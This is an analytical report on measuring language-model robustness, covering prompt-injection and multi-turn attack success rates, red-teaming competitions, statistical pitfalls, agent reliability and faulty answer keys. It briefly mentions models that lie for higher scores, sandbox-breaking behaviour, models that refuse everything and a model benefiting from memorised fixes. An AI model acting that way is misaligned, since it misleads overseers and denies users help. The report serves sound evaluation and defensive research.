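The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Take three imaginary models, each with an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt over 100 scenarios. If attacks on the first model succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 scenarios. If attacks on the second succeed 10% of the time in ten scenarios and never in the rest, 100 attempts at each will break only those ten. If attacks on the third always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, extra attempts will break no more scenarios. A single-attempt score cannot distinguish between these models.

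Differences between scenarios make the formula too pessimistic, but it can be too optimistic when attackers learn from earlier attempts. A person who reads each refusal and adjusts the next message may be more likely to succeed on the twentieth attempt than on the first. However, a service that blocks suspicious accounts may stop the attacker before the twentieth attempt. The tester should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, up to the most a real attacker could make, rather than extrapolate from one.

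### What a failed attack establishes

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. If s(a) is the success rate of attack *a*, then

highest s(a) among the attacks tried ≤ highest s(a) among all permitted attacks

because the attacks that the tester tried are only some of those the opponent may use. Measured vulnerability is therefore a lower bound. A better attacker can raise it, but no number of failures can prove that the remaining attacks would fail too.

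An attack test can overstate the danger if the grader mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, or if the tester faces looser limits than a real attacker would. For example, a tester might make ten thousand attempts on a model without the service's protections, when the real service would stop a customer after twenty.

It is easy to conclude too much from an attack success rate of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of such scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That figure allows only for chance, not for attacks that nobody thought to include.

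A Cisco study provides direct evidence that a set of attacks can be weaker than what an opponent could do. Its testers attacked 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the time against single messages and 24.7% in conversations. Amazon's Nova Micro failed less often in conversations (30.9%) than against single messages (64.9%). But an opponent who can hold a conversation can always send the best single message and stop there, so Nova Micro cannot be safer in conversations. The most likely explanation is that the attacks in the conversation test suited that model less well.

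Cisco (2026) rightly concludes that the single-message rate is no substitute for the conversation rate. Its rankings are somewhat uncertain, because 1,456 conversations across 15 models average only about 97 per model, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way at a success rate of 25%. That margin is too small to explain the largest differences, such as the fall from 88.3% to 43.5% when the testers switched on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

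### From altered words to standard attack sets

The early tests used classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. *AdvGLUE* (2021) applied fourteen ways of altering text to tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Human annotators removed the many altered items whose meaning had changed. On those that remained, the best model tested, DeBERTa, scored about 61%, compared with about 93% on the ordinary items. *PromptRobust* (2023) altered the instructions to the model instead of the items. It used 4,788 altered prompts across eight tasks. Changing whole words reduced performance by 39% on average, about twice as much as changing individual letters.

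These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and both tests defined failure as a wrong answer. People now use language models to write at length and act on their behalf, so recent tests check for harmful replies and actions.

Maple and colleagues' benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Its central measure is the resilience gap:

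resilience gap = share of safe replies without attack − share of safe replies under attack

The testers send each system 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and then send versions of them altered by known attacks. The same automated grader scores the responses to both. In October 2026 the testers reported results for eight open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The table shows the overall result and five of the eleven categories.

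| Kind of harm | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 11.1 | 18.7 | 7.6 |
| Violent crimes | 1.6 | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7 | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Hate | 17.7 | 21.8 | 4.1 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.3 | 17.7 | −2.6 |

The models refused plain requests about violent crime most reliably, but attacks also made the most difference in this category. Under attack, the models did about as badly on violent crime as on the other categories, which a buyer could not tell from the first column alone. The low starting figures are based on little data. With 24 requests and eight models, there were 192 replies per category, so 1.6% means three unsafe replies. The grader also made many errors on attacked models, which makes the absolute percentages even less certain.

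The overall rate of unsafe replies, 18.7%, is an average over attacks. Averaged over the eight models, the most effective category of attack produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time and the least effective 12.0%. An attacker who knows which category works best will use it, so 35.7% is closer to what that attacker can expect. Even that is a lower bound, because the testers did not adapt their attacks to each model. They chose the settings using three models meant to be separate from the eight, although one was accidentally in both groups.

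Three of the eight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. This does not mean that attacks make them safer, since an opponent can always send the plain request. Maple and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the model failed to understand the altered request, the grader failed to understand the reply, or the model recognised the attack and refused. Their data cannot distinguish between these. Only the last would be robustness, and even then the model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack, including harmless messages.

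A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a tester should include harmless requests alongside the attacks and report how many of them the model refuses. Developers adjust the balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests from one release to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor. Anthropic states that the safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, but confirming it requires an attack test on both versions, not just a count of blocked requests.

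The benchmark grades most systems relative to a reference system, so a system can be graded "good" and still often give unsafe replies. "Good" means an unsafe-reply rate between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference system gave unsafe replies to 20% of attacks, a system that did so 29% of the time would still be "good". Only the top grade, "excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1%.

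The figures are also not evidence of progress over time, because an earlier version of the benchmark, from MLCommons, used different models, requests, attacks and graders. That version covered 39 models, all of which scored worse under attack. Its resilience gap for text was 19.8 points, compared with 7.6 in the new version, but the three smaller models in the new version still have an average gap of about 21 points.

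### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some attack results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. The table shows prompt injection figures from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the rest.

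| Model and setting | One attempt (%) | Several attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0 | 0 (200 attempts) |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8 | 78.6 (200 attempts) |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | not given | 57.1 (200 attempts) |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5 | 5.5 (15 attempts) |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2 | 2.0 (15 attempts) |

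A single score is a poor measure of Opus 4.6's robustness to attack. It resisted every attempt in the coding test but failed in more than half of the cases in another setting, even with safeguards. A company that wants an agent to operate ordinary office software through the screen cannot infer from the coding result that the agent will be safe.

The Opus 5 card also reports attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark for competitors' models. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these figures about its competitors, so independent results are valuable. Gray Swan now runs its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron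 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The 94.3% figure is the success rate within 15 attempts, not the chance that a single attack succeeds. If attempts were independent, the rate for a single attempt would be about 17%, which is still a serious weakness. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon are too close to rank the two models, especially as the tracker may use different scenarios from the earlier benchmark.

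OpenAI measures how often its models refuse. In its own tests of attempts to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cannot be converted into Anthropic's measure, because a reply that does not refuse may still be useless to an attacker, and the two companies tested different kinds of requests.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. In a comparison of system cards from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results in four settings and for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, in one setting and based on known attacks, and Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. A developer that publishes unflattering results at 200 attempts can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

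### Skilled people and fixed sets of attacks

Most of the figures above come from attacks prepared in advance or generated by software. Developers and institutes also employ people to attack models, which is called red teaming, and some organisers run public competitions to do the same.

| | Skilled people | Fixed set of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can find failures that nobody had listed, but tend to pursue what looks promising | Covers every listed category evenly and nothing outside the list |
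| Cost | High for each new model | High to build, low to run again |
| Repeatability | Low, since people learn and the group changes | High while the attacks and the grader stay the same |
| Adaptation | Can change the plan after every reply | None |

In one public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models working as agents in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. At two minutes per attempt, that would be about 9,000 hours of work, or more than four working years for one person. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly over the models, a 0.5% rate would mean about a hundred successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

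In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. Both figures can be correct, because the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy first ones, while the benchmark used attacks that The Decoder's article describes as very strong. The competition also looked for attacks that left no trace in the agent's reply to the user, which is harder to achieve. A rate per attempt thus depends on the attackers' skill as well as on the model. For a competition, the number of scenarios that participants eventually broke and the time they took are more informative.

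In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), expert-guided search found far more successful attacks than random automated search on two of four models, but neither method found any on the other two.

A tester can combine the two methods by saving the attacks that people found and replaying them against each new model. This lets testers reuse human skill, but only for a while, because saved attacks don't adapt, and once an attack is public a developer can train a model to refuse it without making the model any safer against new ones. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly for this reason. Replaying is also unfair to the model that people first attacked, because they chose the attacks that worked on it. With a small budget, it is probably fairest to run the fixed set first and then pay skilled people to attack the models that pass.

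### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that studies of attacks and defences use such small datasets and such different methods that readers often cannot tell which attack or defence is better. Common datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. If it succeeded on 90 of 150 against a second model, the 10-point difference could still be due to chance.

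Technical details that few readers would notice also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several setups that a careful researcher might choose, with small differences in the formatting around the messages, the characters they allowed and the model's numerical precision. The success rate varied from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. If another study reported that a new defence lowered the rate from 85% to 71%, the whole drop might therefore be due to such details.

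Many studies also compare attacks that had unequal budgets. One method may use a lot of computation to prepare a single message, while another sends hundreds of messages that each take little computation and counts only the best result. The second method has more chances to succeed and more chances to benefit from a grader's mistake. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a hundred failed attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate before comparing attacks, and checking the apparent successes by hand.

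Their last major criticism is that most studies use settings that let the model give only its most probable reply, unlike most chat services. A model that refuses in its most probable reply may comply in one of the next fifty. A study can therefore report that a model is safe when a user could get it to comply by pressing "try again" enough times.

Beyer and colleagues also present arguments for accepting small datasets and flawed measures. Attacks are expensive to run, so small datasets let university researchers test ideas they could not otherwise afford to test. If a new attack raises the success rate from 5% to 90%, 50 requests are enough to show that it works. Other fields, such as image generation, have advanced quickly with flawed measures.

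This is a good defence of using small studies to discover weaknesses, but it does not help a company choose between two models whose success rates are 3% and 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 1,500 separate requests for each model, several times as many as the common datasets contain.

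## Deciding whether high accuracy is enough

Testing robustness with 24 versions of every question takes 24 times as many answers as testing accuracy, and someone should check the versions first. A company could skip most of this work if a model's accuracy on a task predicted its robustness on that task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that it does, because a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy however the user presents it.

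### The case for relying on accuracy

They tested nine open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, on six datasets that run from easy to hard. On average the models scored 97% on IMDB (deciding whether a film review is positive), 92% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short text), 76% on MMLU, 73% on RewardBench (judging the quality of other models' replies), 61% on MMLU-Pro and 45% on GPQA.

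Each model answered 100 questions from each dataset in 24 configurations. These combined two wordings of the instructions, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions (no noise, spaces replaced with other characters, or random text at both ends of the prompt). Robustness meant strict agreement across all 24 configurations.

Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in agreement. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 extra points of agreement. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, agreement ranged from 81% to 94%. The researchers also analysed published results from ToRR, a benchmark of ten table-reading datasets with a different measure of robustness. Robustness and performance had a correlation of 0.91 at the level of whole datasets.

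They conclude that extremely high accuracy on a task is a reliable sign that a model is consistent on it and ready for use. Researchers could then spend less effort measuring robustness separately, and companies could look for work suited to models among older tasks that researchers abandoned because models had solved them.

Because of the cost, the researchers ran no closed models, such as GPT-5 or Claude, in their own experiment. The paper also acknowledges that the changes were mild and preserved the meaning, so the results may not extend to attacks, changes of meaning or agents that use tools. The paraphrase rewords only the instructions, once per dataset, and not the question itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about a customer who describes the same burst pipe in different words.

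### What near-perfect accuracy guarantees

High accuracy guarantees some consistency across configurations. If a model gets 0.1% of the questions wrong in each of 24 configurations, at most 2.4% of the questions can have an error in at least one configuration, so the model must answer at least 97.6% correctly in all 24. This guarantee weakens quickly as accuracy falls.

| Accuracy in every configuration | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if all questions are equally hard |
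|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 99% | 76% | 79% |
| 97% | 28% | 48% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |

The last column is the random baseline explained earlier, which treats every question as equally hard. Each of the nine models gave consistent answers far more often than this baseline, by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ. The researchers take this as evidence that the robustness is not simply a result of high accuracy.

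The baseline is too low to support that conclusion. It predicts 8% agreement at 90% accuracy, but a model with that accuracy would agree with itself on every question if it always got the same 90% right and repeated the same wrong answer to each of the others. Because questions differ in difficulty, almost any model will beat the baseline, including one that is quite unstable on the hard questions. On BoolQ, Llama 4 Scout had an accuracy of 88% and beat the baseline by 70 points. A model that was always right on 76% of the questions and guessed yes or no at random on the rest would have the same accuracy and beat the baseline by 71 points.

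The IMDB figures are more informative because models have nearly mastered the task. The least consistent model had an average accuracy of at least 95%, but about 19 of the 100 reviews received a different answer in at least one configuration. Agreement across all 24 configurations is a strict requirement, and few users will send the same review 24 times. Still, a company that read only the accuracy figure would expect trouble with about one review in twenty, when nearly one in five is unstable.

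Some of that instability is probably due to chance. Each configuration ran only once per question, at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of chance from that of wording. Chance also changes fewer answers when a model assigns them a high probability, which would produce some correlation between accuracy and agreement even if wording had no effect.

### Models with equal accuracy

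A buyer usually has to choose between several models for one task. The 92.4% figure is a poor guide to that choice because nearly 90% of the variance in accuracy in this study is between datasets, and only the rest is between models on the same dataset. The regression mainly shows that models are more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science.

Within one dataset, models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller gpt-oss-20b only 56%, though their accuracy differed by one point. On MMLU, two models differed by six points in accuracy but by 40% in agreement, where the regression line would predict about six points. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report both cases and describe such differences as modest next to the overall trend. That is a fair description of the trend, but a buyer who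 compared these models on accuracy alone would have missed the main difference between them.

Some of the gap could come from the format of the answers. Before comparing replies, the researchers only converted them to lower case and removed surrounding spaces, so an extra full stop could count as a changed answer. Hua and colleagues raised this objection to earlier studies, and formatting may affect the smaller model more.

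The ToRR results contain an even clearer exception on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables. Llama 3.1 8B answered 4% of the questions correctly but had the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 0.63. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best accuracy, 47%, and a robustness score of 0.59. ToRR measures how far a model's score on a question varies, so a model that always fails a question counts as perfectly robust on it. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness on FinQA is about −0.1. Without Llama 3.1 8B it rises to about 0.6, still much weaker than the 0.91 for whole datasets.

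*Brittlebench* also supports this conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B had almost identical accuracy on clean text, but padding lowered it by 1.9 and 16.5 points respectively. To find such differences, a tester can compare each model's agreement with the level its accuracy predicts, which is the idea behind effective robustness. By that standard, gpt-oss-20b is fragile on BoolQ despite its excellent accuracy.

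### Four dimensions of reliability in agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four concerns that recur across these fields.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Success or failure, the actions it took and their order, the cost |
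| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Whether tasks it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and whether its failures get lower ratings than its successes |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and with what harm? | Violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and their severity |

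The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The researchers kept only the 26 airline tasks that earlier work had verified as free of errors.

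Each agent ran every task five times without changes. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task that imitated hurried users, with abbreviations, missing words and small typos. In further runs, the researchers made tool calls fail with 20% probability, or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

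Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but models varied widely in their sensitivity to paraphrase. When instructions were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to the same few actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can start a different web search and leave every later step building on the wrong results.

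They also address the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that agents are far from that level on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A company can find the tasks that one agent always fails and send them to a person, but it can't do this with an agent that fails different tasks on each run.

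They found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness across GAIA's three levels, which seems to contradict the mastery claim directly. However, in the caption of the figure with these results, they make an exception for reworded instructions. The finding therefore concerns tool failures and data formats, where most agents scored close to the maximum anyway. It does not establish that paraphrases do as much damage on easy tasks as on hard ones, which is what matters for the mastery claim.

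### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Strict agreement must approach 100% as accuracy does, so the two will correlate to some extent. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose measures that exclude the effect of accuracy. If an agent that always failed a task now succeeds on half of its runs, its users are better off, but its outcome consistency has fallen from the best possible score to the worst. An agent can also lose points for reaching the right answer by different steps or at a different cost. The small gain in overall reliability is therefore weak evidence that rewording a prompt does as much damage as it did in 2024, and the newest leading models were generally somewhat less sensitive to paraphrase.

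Tasks also differ in length, and a model that is close to perfect at each step can still be fragile over a long task. Classifying a film review takes one short answer, while an agent may need twenty steps in a row. If rewording lowers the chance of success at each step from 99% to 98%, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all twenty falls from 82% to 67%.

The two teams' own experiments have no model in common, since one used only open models and the other only commercial ones. The only overlap is in the ToRR results, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The studies also cover different ranges of accuracy. The mastery claim is about tasks that a model has almost solved. The agents were not close to solving GAIA, so an agent that is both inaccurate and unreliable on it does not contradict the claim.

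Each study's changes to the prompt have weaknesses too. The Princeton paraphrases are closer to what people type than random characters are, but some change the difficulty. In one of the researchers' examples, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands becomes a question about Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Easier paraphrases can offset the damage from confusing ones, so the measured loss may be too small. The τ-bench test also has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four points.

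The remaining disagreement is whether robustness depends mainly on the task or on the model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues have good evidence that task difficulty matters most when tasks range from film reviews to graduate-level science. Their results for the two gpt-oss models, and those of Rabanser and colleagues on paraphrases, are good evidence that the model also matters when the task is fixed. Measuring how much each contributes would require repeated runs of the same models on tasks of several kinds and difficulties.

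### Twenty attempts at the same analysis

A score based on right and wrong answers also ignores the size of the errors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured the size of errors on a task for which they had human experts' work. The task came from a 2016 competition for statisticians at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference.

Entrants had to estimate how a treatment affected the people who received it when it had not been assigned at random. For example, if people who took a training course were already more ambitious than other workers, simply comparing wages would exaggerate the benefit of the course. The organisers simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect in every dataset. Each team wrote one program from a written description, without access to the data, and the organisers ran it on 7,700 datasets.

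Perrett and colleagues gave the same description to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 programs independently. The table shows the results, with the typical error given in standard deviations of the outcome. Statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

| Programs | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Did not run |
| 5 | Extreme typical errors: 3.07, about 1,160, about 2,570, 112 billion and 219 billion |
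| 8 | Typical errors close to those of the middle-ranking experts |
| 4 | Ran without extreme errors, but did worse than most experts |

The experts' entries varied very little in typical error, with a standard deviation of 0.029. None of the 20 programs matched the best expert entry.

The eight good programs all used an existing software package for a method called causal forests. The other nine that ran, including the five with extreme errors, implemented a weighting method from scratch. Several of these assumed straight-line relationships, although the instructions described the relationships as nonlinear. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017), the original report on the competition, found that methods that model the outcome flexibly did best overall. It takes a statistician to notice an unsuitable assumption in a program that runs without crashing.

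Even the eight good programs had a less visible fault in the ranges they gave with their estimates. Such a range should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but theirs did so less often than those of most experts, despite being wider. One of the worst programs came close to 95%, but only because its ranges were tens of billions of standard deviations wide, so anyone who looked at this percentage alone would have picked the wrong program.

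The comparison has serious limits as evidence about how machines and experts compare in general. It covers only one model, OpenAI's most advanced for this kind of work at the time of the test, and newer models may do better. The expert work was also selected, whereas the model's 20 programs were unselected drafts. Nine teams chose to enter the competition and presumably submitted their best work. The researchers also count as expert work nine entries that the organisers assembled afterwards from features of the best methods. However, the model had the advantage of ten more years of published statistics.

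It is also unclear whether the model and the human entrants could check their work equally. The study's description of its method includes no step in which the model ran a program and corrected it. The human entrants could not see the competition's data either, but they could invent a dataset of the same shape and test their programs on it. With the same opportunity, the model would probably have repaired the three programs that did not run and noticed an error of 219 billion standard deviations. It might well have missed the ranges that were wrong too often, because a single trial run does not reveal them.

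A related objection is that better prompts would have produced better programs. Perrett and colleagues reply that the skill would then belong to the person who wrote the prompts. Their reply is reasonable for advice about statistics, but much less so for a standard setup that simply lets the model run its own code.

The study does not refute the mastery claim, because a model that produces eight usable programs out of twenty has not mastered the task. The researchers also did not vary the wording of the request. The experiment does show that a pass rate can leave out how severe the failures are. If the eight programs count as passes, the rate is 40%. It would be the same if all twelve failures had been only slightly too inaccurate, but two of them were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations.

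### When accuracy can stand in for a robustness test

For the insurer that sorts messages into urgent and routine, accuracy is enough under four conditions:

1. The test messages resemble the ones that customers send, including mistyped and dictated ones, and the model's accuracy is close to 100% on each kind separately.
2. The model is unlikely to have seen the test messages in training.
3. A wrong label costs little, or a person checks it before it takes effect.
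4. Nobody gains by making the model fail.

The first condition amounts to a small robustness test. If the model mislabels 0.5% of messages in each of three forms (plain, mistyped and dictated), at least 98.5% of messages get the right label in all three. Accuracy on plain messages alone guarantees nothing about the other two forms. But the insurer has to allow for the size of its sample. Five errors in 1,000 messages are compatible with a true error rate of almost 1.2%, which lowers the guarantee from 98.5% to about 96.5%.

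Accuracy cannot replace the test when the insurer is choosing between two models with similar scores, when an agent works through many steps unattended, or when one rare error could cost more than all the others together. It is also not enough when the model scores 90% on a task, because agreement could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even after a good result, Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts of a system whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow changes.

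If the insurer is unsure whether a full test is worth the cost, it can start by testing 300 of its own messages, each in its original form and in one realistic variant. If no label changes, the variant probably affects fewer than 1% of messages. If ten or fifteen labels change, the insurer should repeat those messages several times to rule out chance, and then pay for the full test.

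## Using experts to write and check test cases

Before running an automated test, somebody has to check its variants and its answer key. A typing error can turn "There is no smoke in the kitchen" into "There is now smoke in the kitchen", which changes the right label to "urgent". The original answer key can also be wrong, for example because a clerk filed a report of a gas smell under "routine". In both cases, the test counts a correct answer from the model as an error.

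Faulty variants make a model look more fragile than it is. If 2% of the variants have a new correct answer but are still scored against the original one, a perfect model loses 2 percentage points. With ten variants per message, it fails the all-wordings measure on about 18% of messages.

Errors in the answer key tend to hide fragility. Suppose the insurer's model labels 90% of plain messages and 80% of mistyped ones correctly, but the key is wrong for one message in ten. With only two labels, the model's mistakes on those messages match the key and count as correct. The test therefore shows 82% and 74%, a drop of 8 points instead of the true 10.

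### How to check a test before running it

People who know the subject should go through a sample of the test before anybody uses it to judge a model.

1. Sample each type of perturbation separately, because one faulty rule can disappear in an overall average. If an expert finds no fault in 35 cases of one type, the true rate could still be about 8%, at 95% confidence. With 100 cases the limit is about 3%.
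2. Have at least two experts answer each sampled variant independently, without seeing the original, the key or any model's reply. Somebody who has just read the clean sentence can decipher almost any damaged copy of it.
3. Compare their answers with each other and with the key. Include some unaltered items, because if the experts disagree on those too, the item was ambiguous before anybody changed it.
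4. Repair faults that follow a pattern, for example by protecting the word "no" from the typing-error rule, then generate all the variants again and check a new sample. Discard items that remain ambiguous.

A tester who discards an item should discard it for every model, whether or not the models got it right. Removing only the items that a favoured model failed would inflate its score.

### Do altered questions keep their answers?

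*Brittlebench* counts a variant as valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 variants, 100 from each of six benchmarks for each of the four riskiest perturbations (typing errors, deleted small words, merged words and split words). It judged that five had lost crucial information, so 99.8% passed. Typical faults were a split in the phrase "greater than" or a missing "of" or "to" in a statement about quantities. All five came from two benchmarks and two types of perturbation, so the fault rate in the affected combinations averaged at least 1%.

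Three experts also labelled 35 cases for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and they seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. They agreed with one another on 89% of cases, and whenever they disagreed, at least one had seen a fault. GPT-5's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 marked almost no cases as faulty, the experts probably rejected most of the remaining 6%. *Brittlebench* does not report the experts' pass rate, and their sample may have included deliberately spoiled items, as the paper's separate check of paraphrases did. Still, these figures fit a fault rate of several per cent better than one of 0.2%. A rate of several per cent would explain a noticeable part of the losses from typing errors, but not all of them.

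The experts also compared each variant with its original, which makes damaged text easier to understand. Specialists in AI rated the paraphrases. They can recognise a clumsy sentence, but checking a graduate-level chemistry question takes a chemist, who would notice if a substituted term changed the answer.

The pass rate is much lower under a stricter definition, which requires two texts to have the same meaning, not just the same answer. The check of *perturber* used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge this. Changes to formatting and padding always passed, but changes to words passed only 74% of the time. The judge was sometimes wrong. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", a question to which "Paris" can hardly be the answer. The check still exposed two defects in the software, which its developer then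 corrected.

Attacks need more careful checking than random typing errors because an attack program keeps trying words until the model changes its answer, and changing the meaning of the text is a very effective way to achieve that. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore filtered the attacked classification items in AdvGLUE, described earlier, in two stages. Software first removed items that failed to fool two further models or had more than 15% of their words changed. Five crowd workers, who were not experts but had passed a short test on ordinary items, then labelled each remaining item. An item stayed only if at least four of them chose its original label.

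The two stages removed around 90% of the generated items. The paper's abstract presents this as the share that changed the meaning or misled people, which is too harsh, because software removed 60–80% before anyone read them. The workers then rejected roughly half of the rest, which is still far too many bad items to leave in a test. Attacks that used typing errors produced the most usable items. Even after filtering, a single worker matched the majority label only 85–92% of the time, depending on the task, so 100% would be an unrealistic target for a model.

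### Wrong answers in the key

Experts can also miss faults in an answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which a model reads a description, changes the code and has to pass tests it cannot see. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team verified every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems they examined.

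| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the description does not mention | 35.5% | A solution fails unless it contains a function called "get_annotation" |
| The tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The description covers one software bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The figure of 59.4% covers only the problems the auditors chose, which were ones that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. It means at least 82 of the 500 problems in the whole set, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

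A higher score could therefore be a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. The model had learned in training that a later version of the software contained this parameter. On such a problem, a model that has memorized the original fix scores higher than one that writes an equally good fix of its own.

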